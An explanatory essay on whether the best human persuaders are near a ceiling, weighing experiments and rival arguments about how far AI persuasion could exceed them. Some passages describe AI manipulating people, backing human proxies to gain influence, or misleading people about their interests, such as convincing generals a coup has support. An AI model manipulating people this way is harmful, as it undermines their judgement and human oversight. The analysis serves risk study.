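# How Much Peak Human Performance Tells Us About the Limits of Persuasion and Strategy

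## What a ceiling on persuasion is and how it would show

Persuasion means using communication to try to change what another person believes or does. A ceiling on persuasion is the largest effect that any persuader, however skilled, could achieve under stated conditions. The best human persuaders may already be close to that ceiling or far below it. How close they are bears on how much influence a more capable AI could gain. The same question arises for related skills such as bargaining and strategy.

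Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, hired 19 professional canvassers to argue for policy positions in text chats with strangers. The canvassers moved listeners an average of about seven points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can hold a conversation, averaged roughly fourteen points in the same set of experiments. It is less clear whether anything could move a listener seventy points.

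### Persuasion and its neighbours

*Change my view*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes two traditions of thought about persuasion. In one, persuasion is a joint search for the truth through reasoned argument. The other, rhetoric, is the study of how speakers actually influence audiences. The idea of a ceiling on persuasion belongs to rhetoric, where a bad argument that works counts as much as a good one.

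Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through false urgency, rather than informing it. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, access or information. In negotiation, each side has something the other wants, so the outcome depends largely on what is offered. Strategy is choosing moves against opponents who are also choosing theirs, and it may involve no talk.

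People draw the boundaries of persuasion differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's scheme for grading the dangers of its models, counted deception and social engineering as persuasion. Some people who discuss superpersuasion, meaning persuasion clearly beyond what the best humans achieve, include bribery, blackmail and drugs, while others mean talk alone. They can argue for some time before noticing that their definitions differ.

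Peak human performance is the best result that any people reliably achieve at a task. The canvassers' seven points is an average, so it is not a peak. The highest of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, for a champion-level debater who had received coaching. A peak has to be reliable because someone can come top by luck. Each coached debater held about 25 scored conversations, few enough that a lucky run could look like talent, so the researchers used a statistical method that pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their group.

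Headroom is the distance between peak human performance and the ceiling. With a peak of about ten points, a ceiling of fifteen would leave five points of headroom and a ceiling of fifty would leave forty.

### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether a conversation can raise support for a congestion charge. They recruit 1,000 people, ask each to rate their support from 0 to 100, and split them at random into two groups. One group talks to a persuader, while the control group spends the same time talking about gardening. Then everyone rates their support again.

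| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the persuader | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Control | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, which is 10 minus 3, or 7 percentage points. People often give a different answer the second time even when nobody has argued with them, so without the control group the researchers would have credited the persuader with all 10 points.

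Hackenburg and colleagues followed this pattern. They measured attitude by averaging three ratings, and their control group had a non-political chat with an AI. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes a simpler design. Participants read an argument against their own opinion and rated the issue again on an 11-point scale, while 500 others gave a second rating without reading anything. About 30% of the attempts succeeded. Around 11% backfired, but the researchers could not distinguish this from measurement error.

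The rating scale also limits how large an effect can be measured. Someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can rise only 20 points, whoever is talking. The group in the table starts at an average of 40, so its average can rise by at most 60. Subtracting the control group's three points gives a largest possible effect of 57. This limit comes from the scale rather than the listener, since a person who rates a cause at 100 may still be a long way from giving it money.

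Economists often use a measure that allows for the room left to move. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, report results as a "persuasion rate": the percentage who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. In the simplest case, where everyone in one group gets the message and nobody in the other does, the sum is

persuasion rate = (share who act with the message − share who act without it) ÷ (1 − share who act without it).

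If 60% of people would vote anyway and 70% vote after a canvasser calls, the effect is ten points but the persuasion rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If only 10% would have voted anyway, the same ten-point effect gives a rate of 11%. So two campaigns with equal effects can differ greatly in how close they came to the most they could have achieved. However, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later paper, shows that the usual calculation of this rate often overstates the share of people whom the message caused to act.

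You also can't tell from an average how the effect was distributed among listeners. An average effect of seven points might mean that every listener moved seven points, or that one in ten moved seventy and the rest didn't move. This difference may not matter to a campaign, but it matters a great deal to a fraudster, who can make a living from the one in ten.

The ceiling on what people will say right after a conversation also differs from the ceiling on what they will believe a year later. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

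### Four sources of a ceiling

A target-set limit comes from the psychology of the target, the person whose beliefs or actions someone is trying to change. Distrust, fixed beliefs and self-interest can all produce one. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) calculates the limit exactly for idealised cases. In its standard example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict only if that probability reaches 50%. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible may choose which tests to run but must report the results honestly.

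With a perfect test, the judge would convict only the guilty 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate test, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then test positive. A judge who knows all this puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% after a positive result and convicts, so the conviction rate rises to 60%.

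No test can beat that figure. The judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all possible test results, must equal the 30% it started from. Since every conviction needs a belief of at least 50%, convictions contribute at least half the conviction rate to that average. Half the conviction rate therefore cannot exceed 30%, and the rate cannot exceed 60%. This is a strict ceiling that the prosecutor's skill cannot raise, but it assumes a judge who reasons perfectly and a prosecutor who cannot lie. With a real listener, a good liar might do better, and an honest persuader whom nobody trusts might do much worse.

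A channel limit comes from how much a persuader can say in the time and medium available. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds over each. The median conversation had six replies, or about 300 words from the debater. The debater had to fit the case into that length, however open to persuasion the listener was.

Access is a different kind of limit, because a persuader has to reach people and hold their attention. If only two people in a hundred answer a campaign's messages, and each moves fourteen points, the group's average opinion rises by 0.28 points.

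Last, the structure of the situation can limit persuasion. A buyer cannot pay money they don't have. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so even the best fundraiser could have raised no more than £1 per person. Negotiation has many limits like this. The most important is the other side's reservation price, which is the worst terms it will accept.

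The lowest of these limits decides the outcome, so a human record can be at one limit but far from another. If a car dealer persuades a customer to spend all of an £8,000 budget, the dealer has reached the limit of the situation, and no rival could have sold that customer more. But the sale reveals very little about how far the customer could have been persuaded, because the money ran out first.

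### Signs of a ceiling in the data

A record score shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. It is better evidence of a ceiling if persuaders of very different talent all finish near the same score, because something other than talent is then probably limiting them.

However, bunching can be misleading evidence of a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the spread in ability among their 56 elite debaters at zero, but each debater held fewer than twenty conversations, so modest differences would have been hard to detect. After coaching, the group's average rose by one point, which chance could explain. AI reached about fourteen points with the same kind of audience, above the ceiling of nine or ten that the debaters' results alone might have suggested.

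Relaxing one limit and seeing whether the result changes is more informative. When the researchers held the AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So persuaders in these chats were limited by how much they could write and how fast, and the debaters' scores could not have shown how much further the listeners might be persuaded. The tie at human speed also doesn't show whether both persuaders had reached the most that 300 words can do or were equally far below it.

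### What people mean by superpersuasion

Much of the disagreement about superpersuasion comes from people picturing different things. An informal ladder from online discussion of AI risk helps to separate them:

1. **Subhuman.** Less persuasive than a friend or a decent salesman, though perhaps good at explaining well-supported ideas.
2. **Ordinary human.** About as persuasive as someone in your life who badly wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership.
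3. **Charismatic leader.** A match for the most persuasive people in history, able to get some people to devote their lives to a cause.
4. **Hypnotic.** Much stronger than any human, but still bounded. This rung has two versions. In one, a persuader with a charismatic leader's skill tailors the message separately to each of a great many people. In the other, the persuader can get an individual to do some things that person would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible.
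5. **Arbitrary control.** The right sounds or words make a person do anything the body is capable of.

The first version of the fourth rung takes no more skill with any single listener than the third, only numbers and access. The fifth would require a kind of influence that nobody has demonstrated through conversation.

People use the same vocabulary for widely separated rungs. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 462*, put "Superpersuasion" in the headline for the finding that AI beats experts in text chats. The AI's lead over debaters and canvassers was a few points, which puts it somewhere above the second rung. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a higher level. It draws a line from you to the coolest person in your group of school friends, then to a really good salesman, then to Steve Jobs, and suggests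 that AI might go one to three steps further. The post also warns that people exaggerate the idea into godlike hypnosis and then dismiss it.

OpenAI had its own four-level scale for persuasion. "Low" meant content about as persuasive as a low-quality article. "Medium" meant typical human work, such as an op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent". "Critical", which the company described as superhuman, meant the power to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The scale has no level for a model that is somewhat more persuasive than the best human in a chat window, which is what the experimental evidence now suggests. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating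 AI risks* (2025). The company instead handles persuasion through its other policies, including limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

### Why forecasters care

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He did not say which level of persuasion he meant. His forecast has come true if beating experts in a text chat is enough, but no experiment has come near OpenAI's "Critical" level.

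The forecast is important because of the order of events it predicts. An AI that cannot yet run a factory or a laboratory could still get things done if it could talk people into doing them. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a small margin over the best humans would be enough, because an AI could back many human proxies at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The AI may not need to intend this either. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion than about a deliberate takeover.

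How seriously to take all this depends on how far the ceiling lies above the best humans, and there are three main views. The first is that the best humans are already near the ceiling, so greater intelligence would add little. The second, which Astral Codex Ten defends, is that the best humans are the far end of a bell curve and the ceiling is probably well above them. The third is that reach, trust and time limit influence more than skill does, so even a very persuasive AI may change few minds outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) supports this third view with evidence from elections and social media.

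## The view that the best humans are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society, though over decades and with people still in control. But they doubt that it will far surpass people at everything, and they name two skills where they expect it won't.

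"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. It makes the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". These humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor start from chess, where computers far outplay people because the game rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They think few real-world tasks are like this. In many tasks, they argue, much of the error comes from randomness in the world, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They call this "irreducible error" and think human performance is already close to the limit it sets.

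Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and nothing anyone could learn beforehand would improve that estimate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. Over many such elections, a forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.21, which is the best possible, and one who always says 60% averages 0.22. Even a superintelligence could improve on the second forecaster's score by only 0.01, because the rest of the error is irreducible.

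In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two men added that better polling would lower this minimum, and that AI-assisted research on forecasting might too. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't need huge amounts of calculation, so a well-trained team with ordinary software can extract almost all the useful information from whatever data exist.

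The idea fits persuasion less neatly than forecasting, because a persuader tries to change an outcome rather than predict it. Randomness in listeners would limit how well a persuader could guess which argument will work on a particular person. If cost sways one listener and fairness sways another, for reasons nobody can detect in advance, tailoring the message gains little. But this randomness wouldn't limit the strength of an argument that works on nearly everyone. The case for a limit on persuasion therefore depends mostly on listeners' self-interest, which is a limit set by the target.

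### What the prediction rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers often overlook self-interest. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which language models tried to persuade people. In some tests, participants only had to say at the end whether they believed a claim, and had nothing at stake. In others they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any special persuasion. We can't learn much from either result about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

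The same is true of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where listeners had at most £1 at stake. AI's lead over the canvassers in those chats is therefore not evidence for or against the prediction. The table shows how some possible findings would bear on it.

| Possible finding | Would it contradict the prediction? |
|---|---|
| AI shifts opinions on policy more than expert canvassers do | No. A change of opinion usually costs the listener nothing |
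| AI raises more in small charitable gifts than professional fundraisers do | No. Many people give willingly |
| AI gets strangers to hand over their savings about as often as skilled con artists do | No. It has matched people, not outperformed them |
| AI does this to a million strangers at once, with the same success rate | Probably not. The prediction seems to be about skill rather than numbers |
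| AI gets clearly more of the same strangers to hand over their savings than a trained human team could | Yes |

The prediction is vague in places. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human limitations. Their example for persuasion is limited patience, which may not be so minor. If a fraud takes three months of daily messages, patience is a large part of the skill, and an AI that outperformed human fraudsters only because it was more patient would still be better at fraud.

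It is also unclear whose idea of self-interest counts. Someone who puts their savings into a fake investment fund is acting against their interests but believes the opposite. If the prediction is about people's real interests, con artists already get people to act against those, so the question is whether AI could do it better. If it is about interests as the target sees them, the prediction is more likely to hold but much less reassuring, because a persuader can do great harm by changing what the target thinks those interests are. Linch (2026) counts this as persuasion in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* and gives the example of making people believe that all the other generals support a coup. A general who believes that may decide that joining is safest.

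### The critics and the reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write the AI 2027 scenario, answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He agreed that some error is irreducible and that forecasting is one of the more plausible places to look for a limit, but he saw no reason to put that limit at the level of the best humans. He suggested that people would have put it at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (the small group who consistently beat other forecasters) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. He thinks people can easily make the same mistake about persuasion, since someone who had only seen their own village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

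This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the current record must be the limit just because it is the record. But Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for their view of forecasting, which is that it needs little calculation. They say much less about why persuasion should be similar.

Alexander also pointed out that humans got their abilities through evolution on the African savanna, where nobody needed to make the most accurate possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he was talking past them, because they don't think biology fixes what people can do. In their view, modern people can do more than their ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools. Those tools now include AI, so progress in AI can also improve human performance.

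That reply makes the prediction harder to refute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, objects that always comparing AI with people who use AI gives the people credit for every improvement in the machine. It cites the history of chess as a warning. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but from around 2013 the human added nothing. The objection is fair to the essay's general outlook but less so to the prediction, which allows the human team only "simple automated tools" and so excludes a con artist who reads out whatever a chatbot writes.

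The same response challenges the idea that AI overtakes people only where speed matters. Predicting a protein's shape is not a test of speed, yet human accuracy levelled off at around 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Someone looking at the plateau then might easily have taken the other 60% for irreducible error. People at a plateau can't easily tell randomness from their own ignorance, and this applies to persuasion too.

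*AI is Not Normal Technology* also says that events are already falsifying both predictions. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates when given personal information about its opponents. But debates change opinions, which the prediction doesn't cover. The paper also cites several suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and of a Belgian man who had talked to one for weeks. These cases are more relevant because the people acted against their most basic interest. However, they don't show that AI is better than a trained human at getting people to do this, and it is hard to know how much the conversations contributed.

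Even Linch, who considers superhuman persuasion one of the most important dangers of AI, thinks the models of mid-2026 were still within the human range. He puts them between professionals and the best humans in laboratory tests, and between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. If he is right, the persuasion half of the prediction has not failed yet. The forecasting half is more doubtful, since AI systems now rival the best human forecasters, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes.

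Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have revised their claims about persuasion, but they have become a little more cautious about their broader thesis. In the 2025 guide, they said it would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) summed up their worldview in four theses. These concern AI's benefits, the pace of social change, institutions and defences against risk, and none is about persuasion.

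### The argument from evolution

There is also a biological argument for a low ceiling, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on it. People have argued, flattered, bargained and lied for as long as they have had language. Those who could win allies or talk their way out of a fight were likely to have more surviving children, while those who were easy to fool lost food, mates and status. Natural selection should therefore have improved both persuasion and resistance to it until the easy improvements ran out.

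Human brains evolved for tasks other than mathematics, since proving theorems hardly ever helped our ancestors have more children. So it isn't very surprising that AI can now prove things mathematicians couldn't. If persuasion is an older and more heavily practised skill than mathematics, people should be much nearer its limit.

Evolutionary selection for persuasion is a reason to expect less headroom there than in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the headroom is small. Selection rewards being better than your rivals, and two sides can push each other to improve for a very long time without getting near any absolute limit. Cheetahs and gazelles have been making each other faster for millions of years, but a motorcycle can outrun both because it isn't limited by muscle and bone. Human persuaders have limits of the same kind. They get tired, forget what the listener told them last week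 and can hold only one serious conversation at a time.

A defence that evolved against one kind of attacker may also fail against another. The forest birds of Guam had no defence against the brown tree snake, which reached the island around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of their species. People have long practice with human liars, who may contradict themselves or run out of details. Most people treat detail as a sign that a speaker knows the subject, which is sensible when such detail takes a person years to learn. A large language model can produce plausible details on almost any subject for as long as the listener likes.

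But a persuader that differs from humans isn't always better at persuading them. Much human persuasion depends on shared history, and a chatbot can't buy you a drink, introduce you to its friends or have grown up on your street. Some people will also distrust a machine simply for being a machine. The evolutionary argument doesn't settle which of these differences matters more.

### Open vigilance

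In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He reasons that listeners must on average gain from communication, or they would have stopped listening long ago. He concludes that people evolved to accept useful messages and reject harmful ones, a combination he calls open vigilance.

Suppose a man at your door says your roof needs replacing. You compare this with what you already know: the roof is ten years old and has never leaked. You might ask how he can tell from the street. You wonder whether he knows anything about roofs, and you notice that he sells them. If a neighbour who had just been up there to fetch a ball told you the same thing, you would probably take it more seriously, because the neighbour has had a closer look and has nothing to sell.

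Mercier uses this account to explain why mass persuasion mostly fails. Political campaigns, for example, change few votes. He argues that propagandists and demagogues who seem to succeed are often telling people what they already wanted to hear. He also thinks that people tend to fall back on their existing beliefs when they can't check a message properly. If so, a persuader gains little by confusing or exhausting them.

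However, much of this evidence concerns one message sent to a large audience, such as a propaganda poster. In a private conversation, a persuader can also answer your objections, find out what you care about and come back the next day with a better argument. The failure of posters is therefore only weak evidence about how persuasive a conversation can be.

Open vigilance also leads people to accept good arguments, so an AI with better arguments than any human could persuade them without having to overcome their vigilance. Linch notes that short conversations with AI have significantly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reductions lasted for months. Mercier's theory easily accommodates that result, because it suggests a limit on getting people to accept claims that are false or bad for them, not on how much they can change their minds in general. Narayanan and Kapoor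 predict something close to this limit.

Even that limit depends on the checks working. A roofer who quotes only genuine figures about storm damage, but leaves out the reassuring ones, can make a misleading case that sounds plausible. And to judge a speaker's motives, you have to know who is behind the message. If a chatbot recommends a new roof, you may not know whether a roofing company paid for the advice.

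### How much words can do

A blunter argument is that words aren't very powerful. People credit the economist Bryan Caplan with the remark that no ten words could make him kill himself. The argument doesn't depend on AI being kind. Caplan (2016) agreed, in a reply to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AIs are not "automatically nice". But even a hostile AI would have to find the ten words, and they may not exist.

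Ten words can make people act. "The building is on fire. Leave by the back stairs" will empty an office because the people inside already want to live and have some reason to believe the speaker. The warning gives them information but doesn't have to change what they want. This is why Caplan's remark is convincing, since it is hard to think of any ten-word message that would make a contented man want to die. But the warning would empty the office just as quickly if it were false.

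Ten words is also a very tight limit. Someone who reads a chatbot's messages for half an hour a day, at 200 words a minute, will read about two million words in a year, and that many might do what no ten words can. Caplan was also talking about himself, and a persuader who can choose among many targets doesn't need to persuade him.

People who discuss AI risk online sometimes make a similar point by comparing human weaknesses to software flaws. A serious flaw in an operating system can give an attacker complete control of the computer. Junk food exploits a weakness in human appetite, but it might make you eat only 5% more calories a day. On this view, people have many exploitable weaknesses, but none that would give someone else complete control of them.

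Others in the same discussion reply that ordinary methods of persuasion have already done much more than get people to eat junk food. Religions, political parties and nations have persuaded many people to ruin their lives or act completely against their own interests, without exploiting any secret flaw in the brain. A persuader could be much more effective than one who gets people to eat a few more crisps, and still not be able to take control of their actions.

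The comparison gives good reason to doubt the strongest form of superpersuasion, in which the right words can make anyone do anything, but much less reason to doubt the weaker forms. Linch says that superhuman persuasion, as he uses the term, doesn't require inputs that hijack the mind the way an exploit hijacks a program. He has in mind an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

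## The view that the best humans are far below the limit

Bill Clinton is also the main example in Scott Alexander's argument that the best humans fall well short of the ceiling. In his Astral Codex Ten post about the AI 2027 scenario, Alexander treats charisma as an ordinary human skill. He suspects that charismatic people learn more than others do from the same number of social interactions, and he expects a superintelligent AI to be able to do this too. His argument that it could go beyond Clinton has four premises:

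1. Charisma follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle and Clinton at the far end.
2. How far out the best person stands on a bell curve depends on how many people there are. There are enough humans for one of them to run as fast as Usain Bolt.
3. If a natural limit lay close to the best people, many of them would be bunched up against it. In a world where nothing could exceed 15 mph, a lot of athletic people would run at 15 mph and nobody would stand out.
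4. Clinton does stand out.

Alexander concludes that it would be a "crazy coincidence" if the limit on charisma lay exactly where Clinton is, so it is probably higher.

He holds this view loosely. The scenario's writers argued about whether to include superpersuasion and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible", though their story would go much the same way without it. The persuasion he has in mind is also more like meeting a person you would have fallen for anyway than the godlike hypnosis he warns against. Someone unmoved by Steve Jobs might still trust a favourite writer because she seems to think clearly.

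### How records depend on population

The claim about population size is the most solid part of the argument. Statisticians measure distance along a bell curve in standard deviations. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in a billion is more than six above. The chance of scoring higher than x falls roughly in line with e^(−x²/2). In a population of N people, the best score tends to be near the point where that chance is 1 in N, which gives

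expected best score ≈ √(2 ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is slightly too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives a more accurate version, which subtracts (ln ln N + 1.38) ÷ √(8 ln N).

| Number of people | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |
| 8 trillion | 7.4 |

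If there were a thousand times as many people, the most charismatic would probably be about one standard deviation ahead of anyone alive today. Clinton would still be very charismatic, but far below the best.

Chess gives some evidence that records depend on how many people compete. *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, a psychology paper, calculates that the best performance in a group rises by about 0.7 standard deviations each time the group grows tenfold. The differences this predicts were very close to the actual ones between countries, and between men and women, at the top of chess. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009) compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women and found that 96% of the gap would be expected from the much larger number of men who play. Knapp reanalysed the question in 2010 and put the share at two thirds, which is still most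 of the gap.

By the same formula, once there are billions of people, a tenfold increase in population raises the expected record by only about a third of a standard deviation. So the bell curve gives a good reason to doubt that today's record is the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. Alexander has to support that claim by arguing that AI is a different kind of thing from a human, as a car is from a runner.

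It is also hard to know what the bell curve of charisma measures, because charisma has no unit like the seconds we use to time a runner. Psychologists often scale their tests so that the scores form a bell curve, and on such a scale the best person in a billion will score about six standard deviations above average regardless of their actual ability. Clinton may also stand out more in fame than in skill. Sceptics in online discussions point out that famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which makes it difficult to separate talent from being the right person at the right time.

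### Records can be near a limit without a crowd

Bolt is an awkward example for the argument. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) used about 25,000 times run by 5,618 men to estimate the fastest 100 metres a man could run under present conditions. Their estimate was 9.56 seconds, and Bolt's record is 9.58. Their more cautious figure, which they are 95% confident no man could beat, was 9.49. Bolt therefore seems to be close to a limit, even though few other runners have come close to his time.

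People bunch together at a limit when it stops them from going further, as lorries with speed limiters do on a motorway. But some limits get harder to approach the closer you come. In Einmahl and He's model, the number of men's performances above a given speed is proportional to roughly the fifth power of the gap between that speed and the top speed. Halving the gap leaves only about one performance in 32, so the few people who get close to the limit stand out.

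The fact that few people come close to Clinton is therefore only weak evidence that the limit is far above him. Statisticians get better evidence from how quickly results become rarer towards the top, and in sport they have found that the gap between the best results and the estimated limit varies widely. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, analysed nearly 118,000 attempts in Olympic weightlifting. For men weighing 110 kilograms, the estimated limit was 1–3% above the heaviest recent lifts. For women weighing 86 kilograms, it was 12% above in one type of lift and 16% in the other. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) estimated that the fastest possible time in most swimming events was 5–7% below the world record, but that the record in two women's events was already almost at the limit.

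Performance that levels off over time is another sign of a ceiling. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* examined all 147 Olympic events with measurable results and concluded that performances have recently plateaued. We have no comparable century-long record of measured performance in persuasion.

Leonelli also faced a problem that affects persuasion. Lifters choose their own weights, so if someone's last lift of the day succeeds, we know only that they could lift at least that much. Persuaders usually choose what to ask for, too. A fundraiser who asks for £50 and gets it doesn't find out whether the donor would have given £500.

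Alexander could reply that all these are limits of the human body, whereas his argument is about limits that apply to everything. As he points out, light travels millions of times faster than Bolt. Persuasion is likewise limited by both the persuader's brain and the listener. An AI would escape the first limit, but it would still have to persuade the same listeners.

A limit on persuasion close to the level of the best humans would be less of a coincidence than it sounds. Physical limits such as the speed of light are unrelated to human ability, but listeners' defences against persuasion evolved in response to human talkers. If those defences are just strong enough to stop skilled humans, the limit would be close to what the best humans can do. On the other hand, our ancestors mostly had to resist people in their own small groups, so there would have been little selection for resisting a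 one-in-a-billion talent.

### Skill may keep rising while its effect levels off

Even if charisma follows a perfect bell curve with no upper limit, its effect on a listener may have one. Suppose an average persuader moves listeners eight points in a conversation and no persuader could move them more than 16. Each extra standard deviation of skill halves the distance that remains, so that

effect = 16 − 8 × (½)^s,

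where s is the persuader's skill in standard deviations above average. The table compares this with a case in which every standard deviation adds two points.

| Skill (standard deviations above average) | People at least this skilled | Effect if it levels off | Effect if it keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 15 | 14 |
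| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 15.9 | 20 |

If the effect levels off, the first standard deviation adds four points and the sixth adds about an eighth of a point. An AI as far ahead of Clinton as Clinton is of the average person would then beat him by about a tenth of a point. If the effect keeps rising, the same AI would beat him by 12 points.

Alexander's claims about the bell curve and population size are true in both cases, so we can't use them to decide which is closer to reality, but we could use the results of top performers. The one-in-740 persuader and the one-in-a-billion persuader are less than a point apart if the effect levels off, but six points apart if it keeps rising. Researchers could recruit people who clearly differ in skill by some other measure, such as debating titles or sales records, and see whether their results bunch together. They would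 need many conversations per person and would have to rule out other causes of bunching, such as the slow typing that held back the elite debaters Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

Small differences in skill could instead produce large differences in results. To sell something on the phone, you have to keep the customer on the line, win their trust and get them to pay, and failing at any one of these loses the sale. A seller who is 20% more likely than a rival to succeed at each stage will make about 73% more sales, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. If so, the best performers' results would spread apart instead of bunching together.

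### Combining the talents of many persuaders

Alexander also argues that an AI could be formidable even if it never beat the best human at any one style of persuasion. He points out that the best humans have very different talents, such as Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Taylor Swift's ability to make people love her. No human has all of these, but he thinks a superintelligence could.

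Others in the debate add that although any one persuader fails with most people, most people are susceptible to someone. An AI could work out who that someone is for each listener and behave accordingly. How much it would gain depends on whether different persuaders win over different people. Suppose there are five persuaders, each of whom can persuade 20% of the public:

| Whom they persuade | Share of the public that at least one can persuade |
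|---|---|
| Five completely separate groups | 100% |
| Groups that overlap only by chance | 67% |
| The same people every time | 20% |

If some people are simply easy to persuade and the rest are hard, the combination will be little better than its best member.

The main objection is that some of these talents depend on more than words. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that the words that work when spoken by a big, scary-looking man probably differ from those that work for a small child, or for something people believe to be an AI. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), a paper on AI persuasion, lists the lack of body language and first-hand experience among AI's weaknesses. For example, a chatbot that recommends a restaurant has never eaten there.

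Alexander answers by imagining the AI on a video call, with the face of the most attractive person you have ever seen. The evidence so far suggests that this would help only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which also suggests that an AI loses little by having no face. These studies tested political messages, though, and looks may matter more in a romance or a sales meeting.

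A persuader with many styles also has to avoid being caught switching between them. If it is stern with one colleague and adoring with another, the two may find out by talking to each other.

### Learning from millions of conversations

A busy salesperson might have a few thousand serious conversations a year, while an AI system can have millions a day and learn from all of them. Burtell and Woodside give the example of a doctor who wants a patient to exercise more. The doctor may not see the patient for months, but an AI could check in as often as was most effective and adjust its message based on what it had learned from every other patient.

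Suppose one opening line gets 10% of people to agree and another gets 12%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, you would need to try each line on about 3,800 people. A salesperson who has ten conversations every working day would need three years. An AI system that has a million conversations a day could make about 130 such comparisons daily.

Supporters of this view think an AI's greater experience would help most with strategies that work only if every detail is right. An AI might discover, for instance, that a certain kind of person always rejects an argument at first, but often accepts it a week later if the persuader sympathises and changes the subject in the meantime. A human persuader would rarely have enough similar conversations to notice.

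It is hard to find out which attempts at persuasion worked. A company can easily count clicks and purchases, but it can't easily tell whether someone's belief has changed or how long the change will last. Some sceptics conclude that developers won't be able to train models to persuade, because practising on real people is slow and expensive, and models may learn the wrong lessons from practising on other AIs.

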